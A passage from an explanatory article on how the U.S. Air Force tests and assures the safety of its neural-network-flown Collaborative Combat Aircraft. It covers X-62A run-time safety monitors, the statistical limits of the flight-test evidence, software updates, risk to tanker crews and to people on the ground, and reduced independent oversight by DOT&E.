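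A human pilot, not an AI, gave the commands in these tests. The filter is supposed to work whatever the source of the commands, and a test pilot who is trying to break it tests it hard, but a neural network might produce rapid or strange commands that no pilot would think of. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* partly addresses this concern with a simulation in which a neural network flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft and a monitor had to make the X-62A swerve. The engineers had designed the monitor on a simpler model, so the simulation also tested whether the monitor could cope with more realistic behaviour.

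If the 14 test points were a random sample, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. But the testers chose the points to explore particular limits, so the results are better evidence that the filter works on a real jet than of how often it would fail.

Flight testers don't rely on the software alone, either. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the hazards of a proposed flight in which a neural network would keep one aircraft in formation with another. The analysis relied on a safety pilot ready to take control at any time, enough space between the aircraft for that pilot to recover, and scenarios planned and simulated in advance. The paper states that an operational system would need much more. An unmanned CCA has no safety pilot, so its monitor would also have to do the safety pilot's job.

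The X-62A was also tested in easier conditions than it would face in a war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air-to-air combat. A separate Air Force project, VENOM, is intended to address the lack of real-world sensors by giving software the sensor data from ordinary F-16s. None of this work tested a planner that manages fuel and tankers over a long mission.

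### Evidence belongs to a version

One of the main reasons for A-GRA, the standard interface for mission software, is to make that software quick to replace. Colonel Helfrich said in an Air Force statement, quoted by Air Force Times, that the service could rapidly deploy the best algorithms on any compliant aircraft, whichever company wrote them.

This makes a long accident-free record much harder to accumulate. Suppose the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year and the software changes every six months, so each version flies 5,000 hours. Even with no crashes, that supports only a claim of fewer than 60 losses per 100,000 hours, a limit nearly 20 times the Reaper's 2014 accident rate. Training is also getting faster. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, one team took a new kind of neural network to live flight on the X-62A in under six months, while DARPA's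 dogfighting programme could take years.

Evidence from the old version still has some value after an update, since most of the aircraft is the same. If the update leaves the separate flight software and the safety monitor unchanged, much of what engineers know about them still applies.

But new mission software may need the monitor to intervene more often. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 10,000 interventions. If the old software needed an intervention every 100 hours, the monitor would fail 0.1 times per 100,000 hours. If the new software needs one every hour, the monitor would fail 10 times per 100,000 hours, even though the monitor itself is unchanged. Shadow mode could reveal the difference before the new software takes control.

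Engineers can track what an update affects by using an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe. In the border example, the main claim is that the jet will stay on its own side. This depends on three smaller claims: the jet can turn as tightly as the monitor assumes, its position is accurate, and the wind stays below 20 metres per second. New mission software does not affect the first claim, but if it sends the jet higher, where winds are stronger, the third claim needs new evidence.

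The 2017 roadmap called for standard templates so that programmes could reuse such arguments, and for research into how to verify that an argument is valid. Verification is a sensible precaution because an argument can look complete but omit the most important hazard, and the people who write it usually want the aircraft to fly.

### Cheap aircraft and other people's risk

The Air Force wants CCA to be cheap enough that commanders can accept losing some. Spending less on protecting a machine is reasonable when nobody is inside it, and a commander in a major war may accept losses to enemy fire that would be far higher than any accident rate. However, this reasoning applies only to losing the aircraft and its mission.

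An air force might tolerate losing an inexpensive receiver, but a serious collision during refuelling could also kill the tanker's crew. Suppose one contact in 10,000 ends in such a collision. If 100 jets each refuel once a day for 30 days, they make 3,000 contacts, and the chance of at least one collision is about 26%.

For people on the ground, the danger depends on where the aircraft flies as well as how often it crashes:

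expected casualties per hour = losses per hour × area a crash affects × people per unit of area

Suppose a type of aircraft has 10 losses per 100,000 flight hours, and each crash affects 1,000 square metres. Over a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, that means one casualty for every 10,000 hours of flight, ignoring any protection from buildings. Over a desert with one person per 10 square kilometres, the risk is 10,000 times lower. Choosing a route over empty land can protect people far more than making the aircraft ten times more reliable, but it does not help near a base beside a town.

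The two kinds of risk need separate limits. A CCA might have a single mission computer, whose failure ends the mission, and an independent monitor with its own sensors that keeps the aircraft away from tankers and towns. Only the mission computer should be treated as expendable. The monitor and its sensors would add cost and weight, and planners will be tempted to remove them from an aircraft meant to be cheap.

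### Who checks the evidence?

According to ExecutiveGov, CCA testing has three parts: the manufacturers run their own tests, the Air Force makes independent assessments at Edwards Air Force Base, and its Experimental Operations Unit, working from Nellis, evaluates the aircraft. The Air Force's assessors are independent of the manufacturers, but they belong to the service that is buying the jets.

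Some of this testing follows the traditional order. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* describes flights with inert weapons to check airworthiness and safety before any live release. But operators are also involved much earlier than usual. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes their sorties with the YFQ-44A alongside the test wing at Edwards. Early use can expose problems that engineers would miss, such as confusing controls. Such use is less helpful for measuring reliability because the aircraft and its software are still changing.

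Reviewers outside the Air Force have published little about CCA specifically. DOT&E's annual report includes the programme on its oversight list as of 30 September 2025 but has no chapter on it, though it has one on the MQ-25. GAO's July 2026 annual assessment individually reviews 12 Air Force programmes, but not CCA. GAO also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's rapid development route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, which is a warning for any programme developed quickly.

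DOT&E's results for other weapons show why a separate check is worthwhile. In fiscal 2025 it judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. It found only three of 13 systems fully suitable for operations, a judgement that includes reliability. The problems it listed in the others included hardware and software that failed too often. In some cases the system tested did not represent the one that forces would receive, which could easily happen with an aircraft whose software changes every few months.

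The office now has far fewer people for this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, Breaking Defense reported. It had 94 employees before the order, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The watchdog group POGO notes in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

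Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports an expected saving of $300 million a year, about the price of 10 to 12 CCA. Former defence officials replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the Pentagon risked losing essential independent oversight. Removing duplicated work is a fair aim, but the services' own test organisations answer to the services that want the weapons.

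GAO told Congress in preliminary findings in May 2026 that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also saw a greater risk that forces would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Their office had just lost half its staff, so their views are evidence of strain, but not yet of any particular faulty weapon. DOT&E plans to study where the cuts have left gaps in expertise.

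The list of programmes has also become shorter. Breaking Defense reports that 90 programmes were removed after Hegseth's order, some because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. It gives a total of 173 for May 2025, but DOT&E gives the same total for the end of September, after reviewing the list. DOT&E's dated list is the better source, so 173 is probably the number left after most of the removals.

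CCA is still on the list, but 45 people for 173 programmes is about a quarter of one person's time for each. An assessor would have to judge CCA's flight data, simulations, a monitor's assumptions and the argument that connects them, then reassess whatever changed when the Air Force replaced the software.
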